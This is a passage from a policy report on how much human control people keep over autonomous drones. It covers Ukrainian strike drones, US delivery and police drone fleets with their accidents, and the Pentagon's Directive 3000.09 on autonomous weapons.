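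It is less clear that machine selection caused the deaths. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached its target. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building. But a person had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and if that person had been supervising the drone, they would probably have let the attack go ahead.

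Some Ukrainian drones also coordinate with one another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites reporting that groups of Ukrainian drones had been attacking together for much of a year, using software that needed little human supervision. This was the first known case of an army routinely using swarms in battle. A researcher at RUSI, a British defence think tank, said these attacks fell short of what many people mean by a swarm, which is hundreds of drones moving together by themselves. Even when the drones' software decides which one attacks first, a person may have chosen the target.

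### Official positions on human approval

Ukraine's defence ministry says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages, and that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's Defense AI Center, has said that Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*). His statement is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account of the tests in Crimea, unless he meant weapons for regular use.

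Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, went further in April 2026 and called for drones that can identify targets independently (Cyber Daily, *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment*, 2026). Russia tends to resist new binding rules on such weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

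The most detailed Ukrainian text is *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a set of guidelines published by the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. Two of its four authors are legal officers in the Unmanned Systems Forces. The guidelines require attacks with autonomous drones to remain under "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much say people must keep, and apply it to both the choice of target and the moment of attack. They also say that an autonomous drone that loses communication should switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself.

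Terminal guidance does the opposite, since it is designed to continue the attack after communication fails. The guidelines may still allow it, because they define an autonomous system as one that detects, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and when a pilot marks a tank, the pilot has selected the target. But they also tell crews of all drones to watch for civilians during an attack and be ready to suspend it, which a crew cannot do during the last ten seconds of a jammed attack. A strict reading would forbid much of what the army does every day, so commanders probably apply the advice only while they have a link.

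### The argument from military necessity

Some Ukrainians argue that a country in this position cannot afford to keep a person in control of every attack. Put fully, the argument has four premises:

1. Ukraine is fighting for its survival and may use any lawful means that it needs.
2. It needs drone strikes that jamming cannot stop.
3. Drones with human supervisors or human target selection cannot provide enough of them.
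4. Drones that choose their own targets would not cause unacceptable harm to people whom the law protects.

If all four are true, Ukraine may remove the supervisor.

Few would dispute that Ukraine is fighting for survival. Tsvok told the Associated Press (2026) that AI was "not only a competitive advantage" but a matter of survival, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers to lose than Russia. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible". His statement predicts behaviour but does not establish what is permissible. In the law of war, necessity covers only measures that are indispensable to a legitimate military aim, and it must be balanced against humanity (Geneva Call). Necessity cannot excuse an attack on civilians, and Russia's use of a weapon does not reduce Ukraine's obligations to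 them. The first premise therefore depends heavily on the word "lawful", and the argument needs the fourth premise to show that the weapon is lawful.

The hit rates support the need for drones that can strike despite jamming, but they also weaken the third premise. If terminal guidance raises the success rate to 70–80% while a person still picks the target, letting the machine pick can add at most 20–30 percentage points in those attacks, and some of the remaining failures have nothing to do with who picks the target. In other cases, a cable can replace the radio link. For a fixed target such as a fuel depot, a person can choose the exact object before launch, however far away it is.

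That leaves moving targets beyond the reach of any link, and attacks with more drones than pilots can supervise. Both gaps may grow. Beskrestnov expects jamming to cover all of Russia eventually, which would make satellite navigation impossible there. But a drone can still navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, and it doesn't have to choose its own target to do so. The third premise is therefore plausible for some missions and false for many others.

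The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because civilians may enter the area after a human last looks at it. With terminal guidance from 1 km, that look is at most about 40 seconds old when the drone strikes. A drone that flies 50 km at 40 metres per second before choosing a target reaches the area about 21 minutes after launch, long enough for a bus to arrive there. Defenders of the argument can reply that few civilians remain near parts of the front and that commanders can confine the drones to those parts. The guidelines similarly recommend autonomous systems only where commanders know how many civilians are present, can watch continuously and are able to intervene. But watching and intervening require the radio link, and the loss of that link is the reason for using the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) warns that the limits on where and against what armies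 use autonomous weapons are already loosening, and the attacks on petrol stations are an example.

A soldier may also try to surrender, and a drone may be the only thing there to surrender to. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw "only drones" on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. Under the guidelines, crews should use drones, where feasible, to give instructions for a safe surrender, but a drone without a link cannot relay them. Software that looks for signs of surrender could miss the wounded, as with the Kargu-2, and enemies would have a reason to fake the signs. Limiting the software to targeting vehicles and equipment would avoid only part of the problem, because vehicles have crews.

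Finally, a commander may need to recall an attack because the target turns out to be civilian or friendly troops have moved. Defenders of autonomy point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. The comparison holds for terminal guidance, where a person has just chosen the point of impact and the drone flies without control for about as short a time as a shell. It fails for a drone that searches for twenty minutes, as it did for Harpy, because the commander may receive a warning with plenty of time left to stop the attack but have no link to the drone.

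Hoskins objects to keeping the human for a different reason, arguing that approval is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the AI. Automation bias makes this a serious worry, especially when the pilot has only a blurred image of a target a kilometre away. But a pilot who can see that the AI has marked a tractor can still refuse the strike, and no one can do so once the drone selects the target itself. If approvals have become automatic, the army could give pilots clearer pictures and train them on the "tough cases" that Hawley wanted for Patriot crews before concluding that approvals are useless.

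The necessity argument is strongest for interceptors. A Shahed has no one aboard to surrender, leaves little time for a human to approve the shot and will probably kill people if it gets through. The remaining dangers are falling wreckage and hits on friendly aircraft, so an army could allow automatic interception in airspace that it has closed to its own aircraft. Some developers are cautious about automatic fire even in defence. One told the BBC, in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, that his team had left out automatic shooting because they were concerned about friendly fire. He said they could enable it but first wanted more feedback from ground forces about when it would be safe.

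## Delivery fleets and drone shows

A Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance continues its attack if it loses its radio link, whereas the FAA requires a delivery drone to respond with a safe action that its maker fixed in advance. Errors by delivery drones also tend to do less harm. The drones flown by Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, weigh less than 25 pounds when loaded and carry packages of up to five pounds. American companies have therefore been able to put one person in charge of many aircraft, and people now make most of their decisions before take-off.

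### From order to return

The FAA's *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC* (2025) describes Wing's flights around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each nest, as Wing calls its launch sites, holds up to 24 drones on pads in a fenced part of a shopping-centre car park and serves customers within six miles.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Customer chooses the goods and the time | Customer |
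| Daily check | Drone hovers at about 6 feet for a minute and tests its systems | Software |
| Planning | Wing's system picks a drone and a route clear of other flights | Software |
| Take-off | Drone climbs to 23 feet and hovers for 30 seconds to take on the package | Software, once the drone has clearance |
| Flight out | Drone follows the route at 150–300 feet and 59 mph | Software; supervisor can end the flight |
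| Delivery | Drone hovers at 23 feet and lowers the package on a line | Software; supervisor can end the flight |
| Return | Drone flies back and lands on its assigned pad | Software; supervisor can end the flight |

Wing says that "individual flights do not require human interaction." A person is therefore on the loop even for the release of the payload, which people elsewhere have been slowest to hand over. That is reasonable when the worst likely outcome of a wrong drop is a lost meal, though people are supposed to stay at least six feet from the point below the drone.

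People at Wing also mark schools and nurseries in advance as "fly less" areas, which the software can avoid at particular times of day. The software varies its routes so that no one house gets too many flights overhead. A resident who wants fewer drones over the garden needs to reach whoever sets the routing rules, because the supervisor on shift does not choose the routes.

Software also keeps competing companies' drones apart. The delivery company Flytrex reports nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlap with other operators' flights (sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries*, 2026). That is about 330 a day, too many for supervisors to coordinate by telephone.

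### What the supervisor sees and can order

Trevor Wischnewsky supervises Flytrex deliveries from an operations centre in the Dallas area. At busy times he watches up to ten drones, using data from satellite positioning, lasers and other sensors, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. Weather is the most common hazard. He recalled safely bringing back a drone that had just taken off when the wind suddenly picked up.

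Some supervisors are much further from their drones. UPS's drone subsidiary planned to move its pilots to a centre in Kentucky and have them conduct flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio, according to the FAA. Pilots in Kentucky can't see the weather in Florida for themselves, so they have to get all their information from the display.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird drone require it to report at least the state of its batteries and motors, its speed, heading, height and position, and the quality of its radio and navigation signals. The list does not include video, so a supervisor with only these data would know where the drone was but not what was in front of it.

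The supervisor must be able to end a flight safely and abort a take-off. The supervisor must also be able to abort a landing, unless Wing shows that the drone's landings create no hazard. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted the criteria to require explicitly that the pilot be able to re-route the drone in flight. The FAA replied that this was too specific for general criteria. A drone could therefore meet the criteria even if its supervisor cannot re-route it in flight.

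Zipline, another delivery company, has an FAA exemption with 95 conditions, one of which requires the pilot to keep its drones well clear of other aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* describes a different arrangement at Amazon, where software does most of the work of detecting and avoiding other aircraft while remote pilots oversee it. A pilot who is legally responsible for avoiding other aircraft but relies on software to do it is in much the same position as a Patriot operator, because the pilot may have no independent way of seeing an aircraft that the software misses.

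### Lost links, low batteries and blocked landing sites

If a Hummingbird loses its control link, it must immediately and automatically carry out "a safe predetermined flight, loiter, landing, or termination". Wing must list the chosen action in the flight manual, along with the minimum signal strength that assures remote control. The drone may not take off with a signal below that minimum, and Wing must show by testing that the pilot can regain control after a lost link. Until the pilot regains control, the drone is fully autonomous, but only to carry out an action that people chose and tested beforehand.

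The FAA doesn't prescribe a particular response to a low battery. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, told the agency that some drones might monitor their own health and start landing before they lost control. It asked the FAA not to count such landings as failures during testing if the drone came down somewhere safer. The FAA refused to exempt landings outside the sites agreed in the test plan. That seems right for a test of reliability, because a drone that lands safely in someone's yard has still failed to complete its flight.

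A blocked landing site is harder to handle because the drone must recognise the obstacle as well as respond to it. The FAA said Wing's system relied on automated onboard decisions rather than pilot action, so Wing had to show that its drone could detect hazards on the ground and always stay "well clear" of people and obstacles. Wing and three industry groups objected that words such as "any" and "always" set a standard no human or machine could meet. The FAA kept the aim but explained that a test would succeed if it produced no unsafe condition. Amazon has tested its drones with obstructed landing zones and fog, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

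### Approved ratios

US rules normally allow a remote pilot to fly only one small drone at a time. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing is one of many exceptions. The ratios of drones to pilots vary widely, and some are limits in a design standard rather than permission to operate.

| Operator or drone | Drones per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wing, Christiansburg, Virginia | 2, then 8 | FAA decision, December 2021 |
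| Matternet | 20 | FAA waiver, 2023 |
| Amazon MK27-2; Wing Hummingbird | Up to 20 | FAA design criteria, 2022 and 2024 |
| Flytrex, Dallas | Up to 10 | A pilot's account, 2026 |
| Las Vegas police | 4 | FAA approval, September 2025 |
| Sunflower Labs security drones | 6 | FAA waiver |
| Sky Elements light show, Orlando | 500 | Show flown under an FAA waiver, December 2024 |

The public evidence behind these numbers is uneven. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* on Wing's move from two drones to eight is an environmental review, so it covers noise, bald eagles and surface water but gives no evidence on whether one person can watch eight aircraft. Matternet says it spent two years collecting data at a test site after first applying for a three-to-one ratio, according to DroneDJ (2023).

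The pilots' union objected to the ratio of 20 drones per pilot in Wing's criteria, a ratio the FAA (2022) had also used for Amazon's earlier drone. The union wanted the FAA to show first that one person could handle several aircraft, and wanted another person always available to intervene. The FAA answered that Wing would have to test the drone at the highest ratio, without requiring "exceptional piloting skill or alertness", and test probable failures at that ratio too.

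This is a better test than a workload score because it measures whether the aircraft stay safe while an ordinary supervisor is in charge. But the criteria do not require a test in which several drones fail together, as they did in high winds at Fort Campbell. In that situation, the only useful order a human could give would be one for the whole group, such as calling every drone home.

### What a higher ratio saves

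The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that drone delivery would cost about $1.50 to $2 a package if one person could manage 20 drones (DroneDJ). Supervision is a large part of the cost when each person manages only a few drones, but it shrinks quickly as that number rises. If a supervisor costs w dollars an hour, a delivery takes t hours and the supervisor has N drones in the air, supervision costs w × t/N per delivery.

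Suppose a supervisor costs $50 an hour and a delivery takes ten minutes. Supervision costs $8.33 a delivery when the supervisor oversees one drone, $1.04 with eight, 42 cents with 20, and 21 cents with 40. Going from one drone to eight saves more than seven dollars a delivery, while going from 20 to 40 saves 21 cents.

Staff numbers follow the same pattern. Wing proposed up to 75 nests around Dallas and Fort Worth, each making up to 400 deliveries in a 15-hour day, or 30,000 deliveries a day at full capacity. If each delivery takes ten minutes, about 333 drones are in the air on average. Wing would need 333 supervisors on shift if each oversaw one drone, 42 if each oversaw eight, and 17 if each oversaw 20. Doubling the ratio to 40 would save only eight or nine more people across the metropolitan area. Staffing costs are therefore a very strong reason to move away from one pilot per drone,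 but a weak reason to go far beyond 20 drones per supervisor or to remove the supervisor altogether.

### Docked drones for inspection and police work

Some drones are kept in a weatherproof dock that charges them, so nobody has to travel to the site to launch them. Railways, power companies and security firms use them for inspections and patrols, while police forces send them ahead of officers to emergency calls. In 2021, BNSF Railway became the first operator with national approval to fly docked drones remotely, according to DroneXL (2026).

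One pilot per drone was common until recently. Player and Stoltz report in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that the Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four drones at once. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and the FAA has since created a streamlined process for public safety agencies. Player and Stoltz work on regulation for Skydio, which makes the Las Vegas drones.

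The number of drones in a fleet can be much larger than the number in the air. Each of Sunflower Labs' security drones can fly for up to eight hours a day, so three docked drones can take turns to keep one in the air around the clock. A pilot who is allowed to supervise six flying drones can therefore cover 18 docks, as Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* explains. An advertised ratio of 18 drones to one pilot may describe the same arrangement as an approved ratio of six to one.

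It makes sense for police ratios to be lower than delivery ratios, because someone must watch a police drone's video after it arrives to decide whom to follow and whether the object in a person's hand is a gun or a phone. A delivery drone's payload work is over when the package reaches the ground. Four police drones flying to separate calls may need little attention, but once they arrive, someone needs to watch each video feed. A department could give that job to officers or dispatchers while the pilot handles the flying. The four-to-one ratio would then describe only the flying, not how closely anyone was watching the video.

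### Amazon's test crashes

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. Their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, registered rain as the ground, so the software shut down the propellers as if the drones had landed, when they were more than 200 feet up. A software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona and Texas the following month.

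A supervisor could not have saved either aircraft once the propellers stopped. Without air resistance, an object dropped from 200 feet (61 metres) would hit the ground in about 3.5 seconds. In that time, the supervisor would have to notice the fall, understand it and restart the motors while the drone still had enough height to recover.

The people who approved the update were best placed to prevent the crashes. They could have tested it in rain, or kept the drones out of rain until they had. Engineers could also have required a second, independent height measurement before the software was allowed to stop the propellers in flight. The FAA's criteria for Wing's drone require tests of all software that may affect safety and a record of every change. Because a decision like this takes a fraction of a second, people should exercise control through such checks before the flight.

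### The crane in Arizona

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its factual report on Amazon's next serious failure, as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), gives a timeline but no probable cause. On 1 October 2025 a mobile crane arrived at a job site in Tolleson, near Phoenix, at 5:30 a.m. Amazon's ground crew made its morning rooftop scan for obstacles at about 6:58 and found none. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00.

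At 9:49 an MK30 on a planned route about 200 feet above the ground flew into a crane's boom, which the operator estimated was extended to 197 feet. The operator stopped work and was assessing the damage when a second MK30 hit the same crane. A battery caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, though Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* cites local reports that one person needed treatment for smoke inhalation.

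A remote supervisor with only flight data probably could not have prevented the first collision. The recorded track looked normal until it stopped, and the NTSB report doesn't describe what the supervisor's screen showed. Someone standing under the route could easily have seen the crane, since the morning was clear, with ten miles of visibility. But Amazon had FAA approval to fly without such observers and to rely on its detect-and-avoid software with remote oversight. The report does not establish whether that software failed to detect the crane's boom or detected it too late.

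The second collision was more preventable. When the first drone stopped transmitting mid-route, a supervisor could have held back or diverted any drones behind it. A crashed drone and a lost link look the same at first, though, and a supervisor who knows that drones handle lost links by themselves may wait for the signal to return. Police said the two drones were flying back to back (Particle.news), but the NTSB report gives no time for the second impact. If the gap was 20 seconds, a person had little chance of stopping the second drone, but if it was several minutes, somebody should have. Software could close a stretch of route whenever a drone goes silent on it, without having to determine why.

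The crane operator knew about the danger before Amazon's staff could have, but people on the ground often have no quick way to reach a drone's supervisor, or even to learn who that is. DroneXL's *Amazon Blamed for Drone Noise in Spring. Walmart's Wing Flies There* (2026) describes a press report that blamed Amazon for drones over Spring, Texas, although Amazon's listed base was 30 miles away and a shop that Wing serves was five miles away. Contacting the wrong company wastes time when the complaint is about noise, but could lead to another collision when someone is trying to warn about a crane.

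Amazon resumed Arizona flights two days after two of its drones hit a crane, following an internal review (Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The review found no fault in the system, according to Particle.news, and Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions. If the system worked as designed, it relied on people to find cranes, and they looked only in the morning and around midday. With five hours between scans, a crane that goes up at a random time stands for two and a half hours on average before anyone looks. Hourly scans would cut the average to 30 minutes, which is still long enough for several flights.

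### Five hundred drones over a lake

On the evening of 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a 500-drone light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, with one remote pilot. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how the show went wrong. About five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew fixed the network about five minutes before showtime and restarted the whole fleet. The systems then showed green on all but two drones, which the crew removed.

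The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, then collided as they moved into the first picture. One flew towards the audience and hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. Investigators' counts of recovered and missing drones add up to about 48, nearly one in ten of those launched.

Two other errors had brought the drones closer to the crowd. The show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The geofence, a software boundary meant to contain the drones, was set to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

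The pilot could have prevented the accident by checking before take-off that every drone had the right file. The green lights were misleading because they apparently showed only that the drones were working, not that they had the right file. Software could have made the same check and kept the fleet from arming if any file was wrong. The rush before showtime made a human check less likely to succeed. Sky Elements later proposed more time on site, more training, and a call to the chief pilot or a deputy to confirm each step.

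Once the drones were in the air, the pilot had much less control. He could not steer nearly 500 aircraft individually, so any useful command had to apply to many at once. After the collisions, he judged that pausing the show and recovering the drones would be riskier than letting the rest finish, and they landed without further incident. That may have been the right decision, but by then his power to intervene was of little use. A quick, safe stop command might have helped between the uneven lift-off and the first collision. The preliminary report doesn't give the length of that interval.

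One pilot can run a show of 500 drones because each drone follows a fixed path in a closed area, and the audience's safety depends on its distance from them. This does not justify the same ratio for delivery drones, which fly over people and encounter unmapped cranes.

### Accident rates

These investigations explain individual failures but don't show how often flights fail. Amazon has been reluctant to publish delivery numbers, as FLYING noted when the company won approval to fly without observers, so outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate. Small incidents may leave even less evidence. The NTSB declined to investigate an MK30 accident with minor damage in Waco, Texas, though the FAA looked into it (FLYING).

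The FAA's criteria for Wing's drone do not set a maximum failure rate. The pilots' union suggested a limit of about one failure in a billion flight hours, but flight tests could not show that a drone meets it. If a drone flies n hours without a failure, and failures occur independently at a constant rate, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate of one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 1,600 years of flying by Wing's full Dallas network at 5,000 flight hours a day.

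Short tests are weak evidence of reliability. A thousand hours without a failure would be consistent with a rate of one failure every 333 hours, or 15 a day across that network. Most of those might be harmless landings in the wrong place, so regulators also need to know how often a failure hurts someone.

Even a very low failure rate matters at the scale companies are planning. Zipline is seeking approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). At that volume, one serious failure per million deliveries would mean one about every eight days.

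Regulators would also need each company to report how many crashes its supervisors prevented. Wischnewsky's decision to bring a drone back in rising wind would count only if the software would not have turned the drone back by itself.

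## The US military's rule on autonomous weapons

The US military judges its own armed drones under a policy called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023 with a revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, so recent documents contain both names.

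The directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. It bans no class of autonomous weapon, and it does not require a person to approve an attack or even to watch one. Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people keep citing a requirement "that doesn't even exist". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, for example, a Defense Department official says that under department policy a human is "always in the loop" when forces make critical decisions, and attributes the same position to the directive. The official may have been describing what American forces normally do, but those forces could stop doing it without breaking the directive.

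### What counts as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone switches it on, the system can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, who can override them, as well as weapons that no one can override. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though its crew has an abort button.

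Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that must let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions. On a fair reading, this means operators need enough time to intervene as well as a way to stop the weapon. A supervisor with a third of a second to judge a radar track, for example, could not act in time to prevent any damage.

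A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and provide terminal guidance to the target. The definition also covers "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews follow procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous over open desert but closer to autonomous over a crowded road, where its seeker is more likely to find something the operator did not select.

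The operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. An operator who tells a drone to destroy the four tanks at a crossroads has selected the targets. If the order is to destroy any tank in the valley, the software selects them.

The directive excludes mines, Scharre's example of a weapon that kills with nobody in the loop, so they are not autonomous weapons under its rules. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, including through a wire, so it probably does not apply to a fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact.

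### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's main requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates. A commander may exercise all of this judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit. Tan considers "meaningful human control", the standard that many governments and campaigners prefer, just as ambiguous.

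There is a good case for flexibility. Requiring a person to approve every shot might suit a single drone over a city, but it could leave a ship too slow to stop an attack by thirty missiles. With a vague standard, however, an official could defend almost any arrangement as appropriate for its circumstances, and an outsider would have no fixed measure for disputing this.

The rule also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the period and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the system will take and which the operator must take. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, Patriot's "ready" order did not make this clear in 2003.

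The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines to include jamming, decoys and human error. This means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the requirement. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### Two reviews before use

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval. The first comes before formal development, which usually begins once engineers have completed a preliminary design. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. The second comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition reviews it in place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

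At the first review, the three officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps engagements within set limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it, and shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must also have completed a full review.

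Approval covers a particular use of a weapon as well as its hardware. A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Software changes after the main operational tests also require checks that critical safety features still work. These checks are necessary because updates can introduce faults. One update made the sensors on Amazon's delivery drones more likely to mistake rain for the ground.

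The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to help officials through this process. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the Pentagon had not radically changed its policy, and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

### Exemptions and the waiver

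Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against attacks that are very fast or overwhelming in number
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which could include jamming a drone's radio

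The last three exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a sentry gun that selects people would need review. All exempt weapons still have to pass testing and legal review.

The exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles makes sense because an incoming missile leaves little time to react and has nobody aboard. But the software must correctly identify what is incoming. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits this exemption, and in 2003 a Patriot destroyed an F/A-18 with a pilot aboard. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may become more important as fleets grow, because it could cover a combat wingman that shoots down missiles aimed at other drones. The directive doesn't limit how many weapons one operator may supervise under either exemption.

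In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or say when a waiver expires. The duties to test the weapon, conduct a legal review and allow for human judgement still apply under a waiver. A legislative provision catalogued by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI policy, would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and explain its reason and expected duration. Congress could then see whether waivers were becoming routine, though the weapon might already be in use by the time it was notified.

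### Three drones under the directive

Suppose the Army wants an attack drone for destroying mobile missile launchers and is considering three versions.

| Version | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Operator marks a launcher in the video | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Second | Software selects; operator can cancel | Operator-supervised autonomous | Before development and before fielding |
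| Third | Software selects; nobody can intervene | Autonomous, unsupervised | Before development and before fielding |

The first version can keep flying towards the launcher after its radio link fails, because the operator has already selected the target. It remains exempt from senior review only if it has no autonomous mode. If the manufacturer adds a setting that lets the drone look for another launcher when it loses the first, the drone needs that review even if the Army expects to use the setting rarely. This is a sensible way to handle munitions like the Kargu-2, whose operating mode nobody can determine from the outside. However, the rule depends on how the Army intends to use the weapon, so a mode that exists in the code but not in the Army's stated plans could go unreviewed.

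The second version needs review because it attacks. The same drone would be exempt if the Army used it to intercept drones flying at an occupied base. The directive requires commanders to get specific approval before using exempt weapons outside the exemptions, so a commander who later sent the interceptors out to hunt launchers would need that approval.

If jamming cuts the second version's radio link, nobody can cancel the attack, and the drone becomes the third version in flight. The directive counts jamming as a cause of failure, but it has no specific rule that a supervised weapon must stop attacking when it loses contact. The reviewers could insist on such a rule, or they could approve a drone that continues attacking as long as it stays within the commander's limits on time and area.

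The third version works like Harpy, and none of the exemptions covers its attacks. The reviewers would have to decide whether commanders exercise enough judgement over what the drone will hit when they decide to launch it. They might accept a half-hour search of an empty desert but refuse a nine-hour search of a busy coast. If they approve the drone, the Army may field it without a supervisor.

Tan writes that, on a natural reading, the directive means the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and that no reports contradict this. That may be true, but the directive doesn't establish it, because it describes how officials can approve such weapons. Knowing whether any exist would require knowing what officials have approved.

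### When the selected tanks scatter

Tan mainly proposes clarifying what counts as a specific target group. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. The drones might count as semi-autonomous if they find and attack those tanks one by one, because the brigade selected the formation. But the software now has to decide which tanks were part of that formation.

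A tank that drives at 30 km/h can travel 10 km in the 20 minutes before the launch. If it could have gone in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, and the circle keeps growing while the drones fly. Other tanks could also be in that circle, including friendly ones or one whose crew is trying to surrender. Tan argues that if the swarm attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

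Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how narrowly an operator must define a group, and believes the existing definitions need only an update. One option would be to make a selection expire after a set time, or as soon as the group breaks up, unless an operator renews it. The swarm would then need a working radio link or would have to hold its fire. Some attacks would fail, but without such a limit a commander could avoid senior review by describing almost any hunt for tanks as a strike on a group selected earlier.

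CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also calls for a new definition of an autonomous weapon system, but for a different reason. It argues that people still apply the term to the drone or munition, a usage that no longer fits modern warfare. Tan raises a related problem with AI agents that analyse incoming information, propose attacks and carry out several steps of a plan. Under the US rule, a drone that strikes only targets an operator picked is semi-autonomous, even if the operator picked them from a list that software compiled and ranked.

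In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn separate three stages: the decision to start an operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of a weapon against each target. They argue that software that recommends targets to commanders is not a weapon system. The distinction is useful because this software needs different tests from the software that controls a weapon. But it also means that the directive's senior reviews do not cover some of the software that most influences whom the military attacks. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data (NOTUS). A rule about whether the weapon selects its own target would not have prevented that strike.

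### The 2026 revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. Horowitz and Kahn still linked to the 2023 text in mid-October, which suggests that the Pentagon had not published a replacement by then.

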